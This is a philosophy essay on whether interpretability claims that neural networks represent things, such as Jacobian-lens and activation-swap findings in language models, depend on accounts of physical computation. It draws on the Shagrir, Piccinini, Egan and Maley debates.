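# Do claims about internal representations in neural networks depend on a theory of computation?

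## What is being claimed, and three ways it could depend on a theory of computation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, which a training procedure tunes on examples. Nobody writes out the steps by which a trained network reaches its answers. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out these steps by looking inside the network. They often claim that an internal state represents something, such as a spider, the French language, or, in networks trained on the board game Othello, the pieces on the board.

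Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, observe that explanations of cognition often appeal to computations over representations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same idea to neural networks. If representation and computation are inseparable, then anyone who says that a network represents spiders is also committed to some view of what it is for a physical thing to compute. There are several conflicting views of this, so it matters how much of what is said about representation would still hold under a different one.

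### Inside a trained network

A network consists of nodes. Each node holds a number, its activation, and connections between nodes carry numbers too, the weights. A node multiplies each activation that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

Input nodes take their values from outside the network, output nodes give the answer, and hidden nodes lie between them in layers that can number in the hundreds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the usual training method, which adjusts the weights so that the actual outputs gradually move closer to the target outputs. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, and only the activations, which representation claims are mostly about, differ from one input to the next.

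A language model is a network that predicts text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this vector, called the residual stream, as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. A list of $n$ numbers is also a point in $n$-dimensional space, so researchers talk about activation space and about concepts as directions in it.

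One of the two basic ways to look inside a network is to read its activations with a probe, a small model trained to recover a chosen property from them. A researcher runs the network on many sentences for which the property is already known (past tense or not, say), records the activations at some layer, trains the probe to predict the property from them, and tests it on new sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the heyday of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers asked whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer. The work identified many kinds of information in activations but left open what researchers can conclude from their presence.

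The other way is to intervene by changing an activation in the middle of a run and observing the output. A researcher can delete a component (ablation), push the activation along a chosen direction (steering), or replace part of the state with the value it takes on another input and let the run continue (an interchange intervention). Neuroscientists can do very little of this to a brain, whereas researchers can access a network's activations exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly.

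### Three recent claims

Gurnee and colleagues make one of the most ambitious claims of 2026, which Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented to a wider public that July. They claim that a language model maintains a small, privileged set of representations which it can report, summon on instruction and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. The comparison is with global workspace theory in neuroscience, on which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processors at once. (They take no position on whether models have experiences.)

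Their tool, the Jacobian lens, reads activations without any labelled examples. For each layer $\ell$ they measured how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at position $t$ shifts the final layer's vector at that position and later ones, and averaged over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that produces the output scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output that token now or later.

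The best-known example uses the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and the lens picks up *spider* in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of *spider* and *ant* in the activation and left the rest unchanged, the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step prompts like this one, with the replacement chosen at random from the same category, such swaps made the matching answer the model's top prediction 70% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. This is strong evidence that these directions often carry the intermediate step, but not that they always do.

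Gurnee and colleagues summarise a second claim, from Bogdan and Lindsey, that a model can hold the same fact about a person or thing in two formats, or "slots". One is for when the text is discussing that entity, the other for when the text mentioned it earlier, and explicit questions reach only the first. The third claim is that language models have irreducibly multi-dimensional features, meaning features that no single direction can fully represent, which Geiger and colleagues report as a finding of Engels and colleagues (2025).

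These claims are about different things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) urge the field to distinguish a representation's vehicle (the internal item that does the representing) from its content (what that item represents). The result about dimensions concerns only vehicles, so one could accept it without having a view on what the features stand for. The spider claim is about both a vehicle and its content. Williams and colleagues also point out that machine-learning papers sometimes use "representation" for any intermediate activation pattern. In that loose sense, it is indisputable that every network is full of representations.

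### Information, use and error

Even in the stricter sense, "the network represents P" can mean three things of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that a state carries information about P. Smoke carries information about fire in this sense because the two go together, so one can learn about the fire from the smoke. For a network, this means the activations correlate with P well enough for a probe to succeed. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) notes that information in this sense is always true, whereas a representation can be false. Smoke from a fog machine, for example, is not false information about a fire.

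A stronger claim is that the network uses the information to do its task. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues separates the two. They gave a model passages in Spanish and set it several tasks. Using the lens, they found the word *Spanish* at comparable rates in all of them. Then they replaced *Spanish* with *French*. Asked which language the passage was in, the model now answered "French"; asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the direct question and the inferences on essentially every trial, but it hardly affected continuation.

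A model that writes fluent Spanish must be using information about the language from somewhere. The swap showed that it wasn't using this vehicle for this task, so a claim that a model uses information has to specify both the vehicle and the task. Failing to read a quantity off a network is also poor evidence that the network lacks it. Models can break lines of text at roughly the right column, which requires some running measure of line length, but in a related experiment no numbers appeared in the lens during that task. When asked how long the line was, the same model gave a count (46, in one case), numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65.

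The strongest claim adds the possibility of error. A representation in the full sense is an internal state that stands for something, that the system uses as standing for it, and that can be wrong about it. The ant swap looks like an example: the prompt describes a spider, the altered state stands for an ant, and the answer comes out wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this sort of patching as a test of misrepresentation. There is a gap in it, though. The causal facts are that an experimenter changed a vector and the output went from 8 to 6. To call the altered state *mistaken*, one has to add that it was supposed to stand for the animal in the prompt, and no measurement of the swap supplies the "supposed to". (Some would drop the requirement: *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria.)

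### Two subjects called the theory of computation

In computer science, the theory of computation is a branch of mathematics that studies what abstract devices can and cannot do. One such device is the Turing machine, which writes and erases symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. Most functions cannot be computed by any Turing machine, because there are uncountably many functions and only countably many machines. Nobody in the dispute over representation denies theorems like this one, and they don't bear on whether a language model represents spiders.

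The dispute is over what it takes for a physical system to compute, and the mathematics of computation is the same whichever account is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) asks how a physical system can implement a Turing machine, which is an abstract object or at least an abstract description. Its example is a rock warming in the morning sun, through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label the first and third "0" and the second and fourth "1", the rock goes through the sequence 0101, as does a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. On the most permissive account, which requires only that the physical states can be mapped onto the computational ones in the right order, the rock has computed. On accounts that also require the right causal relations, or the right behaviour had the rock started in another state, it hasn't,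 because the sun caused the temperature changes.

Accounts of physical computation can disagree about what a neural network computes, even though it runs on computer chips and chips compute if anything does. The chip computes a long series of multiplications and additions. Researchers want to know whether, in doing this arithmetic, the network also performs a further computation such as "identify the animal, then look up its legs". Knowing every weight doesn't settle that question.

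### How a representation claim could depend on such an account

Dependence of *existence* would hold if a system had to compute in order to represent at all. Showing that a network represents would then also show that it computes, and an account on which it does not compute would imply that it has no representations. The converse thesis, that computing requires representing, is better known, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation". The two are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. A mercury thermometer is evidence against dependence of existence, since it seems to have the function of representing temperature and few people would say that it computes. A defender can answer that the thermometer represents only for the person who reads it, or can adopt an account of computation broad enough to include the thermometer. The second answer weakens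 the thesis, because if everything computes something, as the permissive accounts imply, requiring a system to compute excludes nothing.

Dependence of *identity* concerns which content a state has. Geiger and colleagues hold that the content of an internal structure depends on what algorithm, if any, it helps to implement, because the algorithm is what divides the system into relevant parts in the first place. The spider case shows the attraction of this. A state that meant "eight-legged animal" would also have turned 8 into 6 when swapped for its six-legged counterpart, so that one experiment can't tell the two contents apart. A further test does better. Gurnee and colleagues swapped *France* for *China* in prompts about capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's answer each time. A direction that feeds all three questions is hard to read as anything but the country. Yet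 this reasoning already treats the network as a set of look-up operations applied to one shared variable. Describe the network as performing some other computation, with no such variable in it, and the argument for the content "France" loses its footing. (The success was also partial: over countries, months, animals and number words together, 76 of 192 such swaps put the right answer on top.)

Third, the evidence for representations may depend on a theory of computation, because the methods that detect them may assume one, whatever representations are in themselves. These methods commonly rest on assumptions of some kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers who use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features without labelled examples, must assume that features are linear and that few are active at a time. The Jacobian lens in its basic form finds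 only concepts with a single-token name. When swaps of number words mostly failed, Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or in directions the lens misses. These assumptions concern how networks store information, and researchers could revise them without changing any account of computation. Dependence on such an account arises when a researcher infers from a successful swap that the network implements a certain algorithm. That inference needs a rule about which correspondences between network and algorithm count as implementation. Geiger and colleagues warn that laxer rules may allow too many representational claims.

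A claim can depend on a theory of computation in one of these ways but not the others. It is a statistical fact that *Spanish* can be read from a model's activations during four different tasks, and no account of physical computation could overturn it. The finding that swapping it changes some answers but not others is causal, and nearly as secure. Claims about full representation can depend on a theory of computation in different ways. Someone might hold that a state's content comes from what training shaped it to track, which makes content independent of any algorithm, and still need to match the network to an algorithm to find the state. Their claim would depend on an account of computation only for its evidence. Someone else, persuaded by the thermometer example, might deny that representing requires computing but still hold that a language model's hidden states, which lie between input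 text and output text, get their particular contents only from the computation they take part in.

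## The view that computation requires representation

On the semantic view, what a physical system computes depends at least partly on what its states represent. A system without representations could still change state in a regular way, as a stomach or a storm does, but it would not compute anything. If this is right, it is hard to establish that a neural network computes something before establishing that it represents something.

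The slogan "no computation without representation" goes back to Fodor's work in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor held that people think in a language of thought, whose words (such as JOHN, LOVES and MARY) combine into sentences, and that thinking consists of manipulating these symbols by mechanical rules.

Those who accept the slogan interpret it differently. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, distinguishes two questions: whether a system computes at all, and which computation it performs. Fodor used content only to answer the first. He thought an adding machine computes and the solar system doesn't because only the adding machine processes representations, but he classified computations by the form of their symbols, regardless of meaning. Shagrir thinks content matters to both questions. So does Sprevak (2010), in *Computation,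 individuation, and the received view on representation*, who requires only that a state be about something and accepts any type of content. Rescorla has put forward a version of the main argument for the view that computation requires representation, but he does not fully defend that view. He thinks content helps define some computations, notably in cognitive science, but not others.

### Arguments from examples and from functions

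Laptops, chess machines and brains all seem to handle information about something, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not. Shagrir argues that accounts of computation that leave out content have trouble separating these two groups, and that content is therefore the best candidate for what distinguishes them.

Rescorla's counterexample is a vending machine that takes 5- and 10-cent coins, passes through three internal states and releases a Coke, with change if necessary. The machine follows its table of rules whether or not anyone says that a certain state "represents" that the customer owes five cents more. Shagrir accepts this, but replies that an old-style vending machine implements an automaton (an abstract machine defined by its inputs, outputs, states and rules) without computing anything. He argues that virtually every physical system implements some automaton, so if that were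 enough for computation, calling a process a computation would add nothing to calling it physical. This is a fair worry, but it doesn't show that content is what distinguishes computation from other physical processes, and it gives someone who thinks vending machines do compute no reason to change their mind.

Another argument starts from the way people describe computations:

1. To say what a system computes is to name a function, such as addition.
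2. Addition relates numbers to numbers. Other functions that systems compute relate chess positions to moves, or patterns of light to shapes.
3. The system itself contains only voltages, marbles or firing neurons.
4. So it computes the function only if these physical states stand for the numbers, positions or shapes.

Sprevak supports this with two machines that perform the same calculation, one with electrical signals and the other with marbles. He argues that the machines, though physically unlike, perform the same calculation because their inputs and outputs have the same content. In *Rejecting the Received View*, Dewhurst argues instead that machines perform the same computation if their parts process digits in the same way, whatever the digits consist of. He accepts that, on his account, two machines with matching inputs and outputs but different internal workings perform different computations.

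The second premise is the weak one. Computability theory can describe everything a Turing machine does as a function from strings of symbols to strings of symbols, without mentioning what the strings mean. Piccinini (2008), in *Computation without Representation*, appeals to this practice in rejecting the semantic view. Shagrir answers that talk about strings derives from talk about numbers, and that mathematicians can study the form of a computation while setting its content aside. Neither argument seems to settle the question. But a string of symbols presupposes that only some physical differences count as differences between symbols, and Shagrir's main argument is about what determines which ones do.

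### One gate, two functions

Sprevak describes an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the gate computes AND, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the labels are swapped, it computes OR, whose output is 0 only if both inputs are 0. This doesn't persuade Dewhurst, who would treat a description of the gate in volts as the whole computational description and let the gate's users interpret it as AND or OR.

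Shagrir's gate is more troublesome, because its two readings disagree about which voltages count as the same symbol. In the version that Shagrir gave in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), voltages run from 0 to 10. Call anything under 2.5 volts low, 2.5 to 5 medium, and 5 to 10 high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in every other case. (His 2022 book uses 0–3, 4–6 and 7–10 volts, to the same effect.)

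| Inputs (in either order) | Output | Low and medium as 0, high as 1 | Low as 0, medium and high as 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

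Under each grouping, the same digits going in always give the same digit coming out, so each yields a complete truth table:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | AND (low and medium as 0) | OR (medium and high as 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the inputs are 4 volts and 8 volts, for example, the output is medium. The gate has then turned 0 and 1 into 0 on the AND grouping, but 1 and 1 into 1 on the OR grouping.

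The same problem arises in larger devices. Shagrir pairs this gate with another whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. With medium as 0, the pair adds two binary digits, so that 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for two. With medium as 1, both gates are OR gates, and 1 and 1 give 11. Shagrir claims only that some systems implement more than one automaton, which is much weaker than Hilary Putnam's claim that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. Each of Shagrir's groupings also follows the gate's actual causes and effects.

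From such devices he argues as follows:

1. One physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. Which of them counts as the system's computation can vary with the task it performs.
3. So something beyond the system's own physical structure has to settle which one counts.
4. What settles it is, at least in part, what the states represent.

If low and medium voltages both stand for zero and high voltage stands for one, the gate computes AND. If low stands for zero and medium and high both stand for one, it computes OR. The voltages could stand for apples and oranges instead of numbers, since all that matters is which voltages have the same content.

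Some philosophers reject the second step of the argument. They hold that the gate has a single, three-valued computational structure, so there is no need to choose between AND and OR. Shagrir objects that this makes it too hard for two systems to count as performing the same computation. Suppose one neuron in Mary's visual system had three stable levels of firing and its counterpart in Paul's had two. Their visual systems would then perform different computations even if both worked out depth in the same way, and a science of vision could hardly generalise from one person to another.

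### Fixing the grouping without content

Suppose the first three steps hold. Piccinini agrees that something outside the gate must determine which function it computes, but he looks for it in the surrounding mechanism. If the gate's output drives an arm that moves only when the output is high, then low and medium outputs have the same effect. We can therefore group them together and conclude that the gate computes AND, without saying what any voltage represents.

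Shagrir replies that the arm's movements may divide three ways too, which raises the same question of how to group them. Perhaps a medium output moves the arm a little and a high output moves it a lot. The gate then computes AND if "movement" means a large movement, and OR if it means any movement. Appealing to whether the arm reaches the apples may not settle the question, because a medium movement may reach the small apples while only a large one reaches the rest.

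Oron Shagrir and the philosopher Frances Egan have argued over a simpler case, a gate with two voltage levels, high and low. Its output is low only when both inputs are low. In the first set-up, pressing a sensor produces a high input and a high output moves an arm, so pressing either of two sensors moves it. In the second, pressing a sensor produces a low input and a low output moves the arm, so moving it takes pressing both. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir says that OR explains the movement in the first set-up and AND in the second, and that the content of the voltages accounts for the difference. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference is causal. She argues that once we know how the device behaves under different voltages, appealing to content adds nothing. She seems to be right about this case, because the description of the two set-ups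 above fixes OR and AND without mentioning content. But that description assumes that "pressed" and "moved" each have two values, and the assumption fails if the arm can also move a little.

Other proposals give the environment a greater role in determining what a system computes. Fresco (2021), in *Long-Arm Functional Individuation of Computation*, appeals to the system's interaction with its surroundings. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, appeal to teleological function, meaning what a component is there to do. Shagrir's book does not rule out such accounts. It claims only that nobody had yet shown that any of them removes the indeterminacy in every case.

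The same demand is awkward for the semantic view. In his examples, Shagrir stipulates that, say, low and medium voltages stand for apples and high for oranges, and the grouping follows. But the view also has to explain why medium stands for apples, by citing something such as what usually causes the medium voltage, what a designer intended, or what evolution or training selected it for. If such facts are definite enough to settle what the voltage stands for, they may be definite enough to settle the grouping directly. Miłkowski (2017), in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, makes the related point that without information about how a circuit is used, the semantic account does no better than its rivals at telling AND from OR.

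Shagrir answers the suggestion that such facts could fix the computation alone. If they always pick out the same automaton as content does, they explain what content is, and content still fixes the computation. If they sometimes pick out a different one, we have to choose between the two, and he gives an example to show how. A device's low output stands for apples and its medium and high outputs for oranges, but only a high output moves the arm. To explain how the device sorts fruit we need OR, because its two output values correspond to the two fruits. AND explains only the arm's movement. Scientists give computational explanations of tasks that involve content, such as detecting edges in a scene, so content must sometimes determine which computation is relevant.

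I find this persuasive for a limited range of cases.

When we want to explain how a system recognizes or infers something, content helps to identify the computation because the question already refers to content. Most questions about language models are of this sort, such as how the model works out the number of legs. Nothing follows about systems that have no content, and Shagrir concedes that his argument does not deal with them directly. For those systems, he falls back on the argument from examples.

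### The same weights in another environment

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines content externalism as the position that the contents of our attitudes depend on items in the external world. Content externalism and the semantic view together imply externalism about computation, the position that two physically identical systems can compute different things because their surroundings differ.

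Shagrir adapts a thought experiment of Davies's to make the point. A component of a visual system determines depth from the difference between the two eyes' images. In another species, a physically identical component belongs to the auditory system and determines a property of sounds. Davies and Tyler Burge hold that the difference in content is enough to make these different computations. But Shagrir thinks a calculator whose digits came to stand for fruit would still perform the same computation, because the boundaries between its symbols would not change. On his view, the computation changes only if the states are grouped differently, for instance if a component's medium state has the same content as its low state in one creature and as its high state in the other.

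The same could happen to a trained network whose output unit takes low, medium and high values, where low and medium stand for apples and high for oranges. Suppose an engineer copies the weights to another site, where oranges produce the medium value. The network performs the same multiplications and additions as before. If medium now stands for oranges, then on Shagrir's account the network computes something else. But perhaps medium still stands for apples and the network is making mistakes. The answer depends on whether content comes from the site where the network was trained or the one where it now runs, and the semantic view alone doesn't settle this.

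Rescorla gives an example where error depends on the surroundings in this way. A computer evaluates an instruction in the programming language Scheme to find the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20, and returns 5. That is correct among people who write numbers in base 10. But among people who use base 13, "20" means twenty-six, which is not divisible by 5, so the same physical process gives a wrong answer. Miłkowski objects that Scheme's official specification defines its number notation, so the base-13 society has merely misunderstood the language. But he grants that a version with base 8 would avoid the objection and that the example raises a deeper point.

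In *Individualism, computation and perceptual content*, Egan accepts that contents depend on the environment but resists externalism about computation. She argues that computational states do not have their contents essentially, so the computation stays the same when the contents change. Piccinini accepts that outside facts help to fix a computation but denies that they are facts about content. The possibility that the same weights could compute something else in a different environment therefore doesn't depend on the semantic view. Anyone who accepts that possibility, whether because of content or because of other outside facts, needs to know what a network's inputs and outputs are connected to, as well as its weights, before saying what it computes.

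### Arguing from computation to representation

On the semantic view, the claim that a network identifies an animal and then looks up how many legs it has does not support the conclusion that the state between those steps represents the animal. That view holds that the network performs this computation, rather than another that also fits its activations, partly because the state represents an animal. The conclusion may be true, but anyone who doubts it has the same reason to doubt the premise.

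Piccinini raises the general problem that a theory that explains content by computation becomes circular if computation itself depends partly on content. Geiger and colleagues hold that a structure's content depends on the algorithm it helps to implement. Their view would face this problem if combined with the semantic view of what makes an algorithm the right one. Shagrir accepts the point and concludes that a semantic account of computation needs a separate account of where content comes from.

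It seems easy to explain why the words in a language model's input and output have meaning. People use them to mean something, and this holds whatever algorithm the model runs. But that explanation doesn't cover the states in between. Shagrir, following Sprevak, allows that some computations have representations only at the input and output. So even if computation requires representation, and even if a language model computes, it doesn't follow that any hidden state represents anything. Showing that would require evidence about the hidden states themselves, such as what they vary with or what training shaped them to track.

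Shagrir's distinction between implementing and computing offers another way to avoid the circle. He holds that implementation involves no content, so a researcher could show that a network implements a certain automaton without assuming that the network's states represent anything. But this would not establish the conclusion, since a network may implement several automata, just as the gate implements both AND and OR.

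Dewhurst sees a deeper problem, arguing that content is relative to an observer and that, on the semantic view, computation is therefore relative to an observer too. His example, adapted from Daniel Dennett, is a vending machine built for American quarters that also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. Which coin an internal state stands for depends on such things as the country the machine is in. The example does not establish Dewhurst's conclusion, because which country a machine is in does not depend on anyone's point of view. But his objection would apply if a researcher labelled a network's hidden state "animal" with no further grounds for the label. On the semantic view, the network's supposed computation would then depend on the researcher's choice of label.

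Representation could instead be explained by computation. Coelho Mollo observes in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation* that philosophers have mostly used representation to explain computation and have paid little attention to how computation could help explain representation. This reversed explanation would let the inference about the animal count as evidence again, but only if its account of computation leaves content out.

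## Accounts of computation that do without representation

A digital computer can alphabetize strings of letters even if the strings mean nothing. Piccinini uses this example against the semantic view in *Does Computation Require Representation?*. Given "qzv", "bxk" and "mmp", a sorting program returns "bxk", "mmp" and "qzv", and it would be odd to say the program wasn't computing just because the letters had no meaning. But a definition of computation that leaves out content still has to exclude rocks and storms, which the most permissive accounts don't. Piccinini designed his mechanistic account to exclude most things without appealing to content.

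### The account, clause by clause

In Piccinini's 2015 version, a physical system computes if it is a mechanism and one of its functions is to manipulate medium-independent vehicles according to a rule.

A mechanism is a set of parts organised so that their activities together produce some capacity. *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini, 2007) uses calculators and computers as examples. They consist of processors and memory units, which consist of registers and circuits, which consist of logic gates. A gate has parts too, but the explanation of how they work is electronic rather than computational.

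A function is what something is for. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping is their function. Piccinini later defined functions as causal contributions to the goals of organisms, which covers artefacts as well as organs. Anything with a function can fail to perform it, so a computing mechanism can miscompute by returning one output when its function was to return another. Piccinini points out that a sorting device can miscompute whether or not it represents anything. So on his account, a network's wrong answers don't by themselves show that any of its states represent anything.

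Piccinini uses "vehicle" to mean a physical variable whose values can enter a system, change inside it and leave. A vehicle need not represent anything. A rule is any mapping from inputs, and perhaps internal states, to outputs, and the system needn't contain a statement of it.

A vehicle is medium-independent if the rule for manipulating it depends only on differences along certain dimensions of the material. A NOT gate's rule is to turn each of two states into the other, so the gate can be built with voltages, water pressures or marbles. The rule for burning methane, by contrast, applies to a specific substance. Corkscrews are a less obvious case. They come in many designs and materials, but Piccinini counts them as medium-dependent, presumably because they all have to remove corks.

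Digital computing is the special case in which the vehicles are strings of digits. A digit is a type of state that the mechanism handles in one way, whatever small physical differences there are between instances of it. Consider a circuit that adds 0110 and 0011 and returns 1001. People read this as six plus three makes nine, but Piccinini describes it as an operation on strings. The circuit combines the digits column by column from the right and passes on a carry where there is one. The wiring and the timing determine which digit belongs to which column, so a carry that arrives too late spoils the result. Timing also helps to define the digits themselves. A memory cell that switches from one voltage to another passes through all the values in between, but it does so while nothing else in the machine responds to it, so those values count as no digit at all. (Shagrir's gate, with its two workable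 groupings of voltages, is a challenge to the claim that functional roles always settle what the digits are.)

### What the account excludes

Planetary systems and the weather don't compute because they have no functions. They also lack inputs in the required sense of things that enter the system, persist in it and leave.

Digestion is harder to exclude, since the digestive system is a mechanism with functions, inputs and outputs. Piccinini excludes it because it doesn't process strings. Bites of food come in indefinitely many sizes and compositions, and the body mixes them into a fairly uniform mass, so their order makes little difference. He treats this as an empirical claim that the science of digestion could overturn. A programmable loom executes a program, but it doesn't count as computing because it performs the same operations whatever thread goes in. A genuinely random generator of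 numerals produces strings, but it doesn't count either, because no rule specifies which digit comes next.

Some cases remain unclear. Many things can count as a single logic gate, because a gate needs only two kinds of input and an output that stands in a definite logical relation to them. Piccinini is content to leave that boundary vague. A lone gate computes something trivial, and building anything more requires gates whose outputs can serve as inputs to other gates, with the right wiring, timing and power supply. When a reader asked whether simple enzymes would count as computing, he replied that some people say bacteria compute and that the question was empirical. He also allowed that fundamental physical processes, which have no functions, might compute in some weaker sense, which he was then writing about with the engineer Neal Anderson.

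### Which neural networks compute

Piccinini (2008), in *Some neural networks compute, others don't*, divides networks into three groups. Some compute classically, including ordinary digital computers, which are very large networks of logic gates. Others compute non-classically, and a third group, which may well include brains, doesn't compute at all. Piccinini uses "compute" in its computer science sense, which *Computing Mechanisms* explains as generating strings of digits from strings of digits by a general rule.

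A network passes this test if its inputs and outputs fall into finitely many types, their arrangement matters, and one rule covers all of them. Piccinini thinks most artificial neural networks, which he calls connectionist systems, pass. Their activations may vary continuously, but in most models an input or output value counts only when it is close to a standard value at a certain time, so an output of 0.97 might count as 1. Digital computers treat continuously varying voltages in the same way.

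Classical and non-classical computation seem to differ in what happens between input and output. A digital computer's computation divides into smaller computations that its gates perform. Piccinini holds that a typical connectionist system's computation doesn't divide in this way. The system's parts explain what it does, but they don't perform simpler computations that add up to the whole, so in this respect the entire network resembles a single gate. The network also doesn't execute a program, and in *Connectionist Computation* Piccinini concludes from this that computing does not require executing programs.

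A network fails the test if its signals don't form strings of digits. In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini notes that neurons fire in all-or-none spikes but their firing rates vary by degrees, and that mainstream studies of the nervous system have found no discrete time steps that matter to its working. He did not treat this as proof that brains don't compute. In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition*, Piccinini and Bahar argue that neural processes do compute, in a generic sense that requires only medium-independent vehicles and a rule. They still deny that the brain is a digital computer, and also deny that it is an analog one. The main change was that the word "computation" covered more. The use of "non-classical" has changed too, since the non-classical networks of 2008 computed in the digital sense, while *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*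 applies the word to computation that isn't digital.

### A transformer on a chip

The language models described earlier are mostly transformers, networks whose layers move information between positions in a text. Whether a transformer computes, and what it computes, depends on how we describe it.

There is little to argue about at the level of the chip. Suppose an activation has the value 1.5. In a common 16-bit format, the chip stores it as 0011111000000000, and its circuits operate on such strings by fixed rules. Changing the last bit gives a string with the value 1.501 (rounded), and changing the sixth bit from the left instead gives one with the value 0.75. At the level of the circuits, each change simply produces a different string. In the network's arithmetic, however, 1.501 is nearly the same as 1.5, while 0.75 is half of it.

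The network also passes the digital test if one looks only at its inputs and outputs. Tokens come from a finite vocabulary, their order matters, and the weights determine one rule that applies to every sequence up to the maximum length. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, its output is also a token. If it picks at random, the chip normally generates the "random" numbers by a rule from a starting number, which can count as another input.

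The hidden activations, however, aren't digits as parts of the network. The network uses them without requiring them to settle near standard values, and small differences between them can affect later layers. They still qualify as vehicles on the generic account. The rule for each layer is defined only in terms of numerical values, so a device that used light or water pressure could follow it too.

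| Description | What varies | Strings of digits? | Medium-independent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chip | Bits in memory | Yes | Yes |
| The network, from input to output | Tokens | Yes | Yes |
| The network, layer by layer | Real-valued activations | No | Yes |

The third row matters for the claim that a model first identifies the animal that spins webs and then looks up how many legs it has. On the 2007 account, a transformer is probably like other connectionist systems in having no smaller computations inside it. "Identify the animal" could then describe a cause of the output, which a swap experiment could confirm, but not a step in the network's digital computation. On the generic account, it could be a computational step.

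Each activation could count as a digit, since it is a string of 16 bits and so has only 65,536 possible forms. But an engineer can run the same weights with 32-bit numbers and get almost the same behaviour from entirely different strings. If it is still the same network, its identity can't depend on those strings.

A different objection is that when a neural network runs on a computer, only the chip computes, just as a computer simulating a storm computes but the storm doesn't. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* describes deep networks on computers as brute-force simulations of processes that are not fundamentally algorithmic. The comparison with a storm fails for the output, because a simulated network returns the same tokens that a network built from physical units would, whereas a simulated storm produces no rain. The objection is stronger for the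 hidden layers. The mechanistic account explains computing by parts with functions, but the chip uses the same circuits for one unit after another, so no fixed piece of hardware is the unit. Piccinini's 2025 essay recognises a level of computational architecture between algorithms and hardware, with components such as processors and neural circuits. Units of a simulated network might belong there, but someone would have to show that they do.

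### Maley's dilemma

Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that the account's requirement of medium independence doesn't work. Is a process medium-independent because of how it behaves, or because someone defined its rule without reference to a medium?

Suppose a mechanism computes if its function is to behave in a way that depends on only some physical properties of its inputs. Neurons then seem to qualify, since whether a neuron fires depends on voltages and not on colour or temperature. But so does an ordinary cylinder lock. Its input is the pattern of heights along the key, its internal state is the position of the pins, and its output is whether the cylinder turns. Only the heights matter, so the key can be brass or steel, hot or cold. The lock is a mechanism whose function is to respond to keys in this way, so it computes.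 By the same reasoning, so do lawn sprinklers, torque wrenches and the Watt governor, a device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. This criterion therefore violates Piccinini's own requirement that an account of computation should not count the wrong things as computing.

If medium independence instead comes from a definition, a device built to implement an abstract machine has a medium-independent rule from the start, because computer scientists define such machines without mentioning any material. Neurons have no such definition, and if researchers stipulated one, they would be assuming that neurons compute, which the account was supposed to help them find out.

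Piccinini and Bahar call spikes medium-independent because they are similar whether the stimulus is a sight or a sound, and because a silicon circuit could also produce them. Maley replies that the first reason concerns what causes the spikes, and that the second shows only that different materials can serve the same function, as they can in corkscrews.

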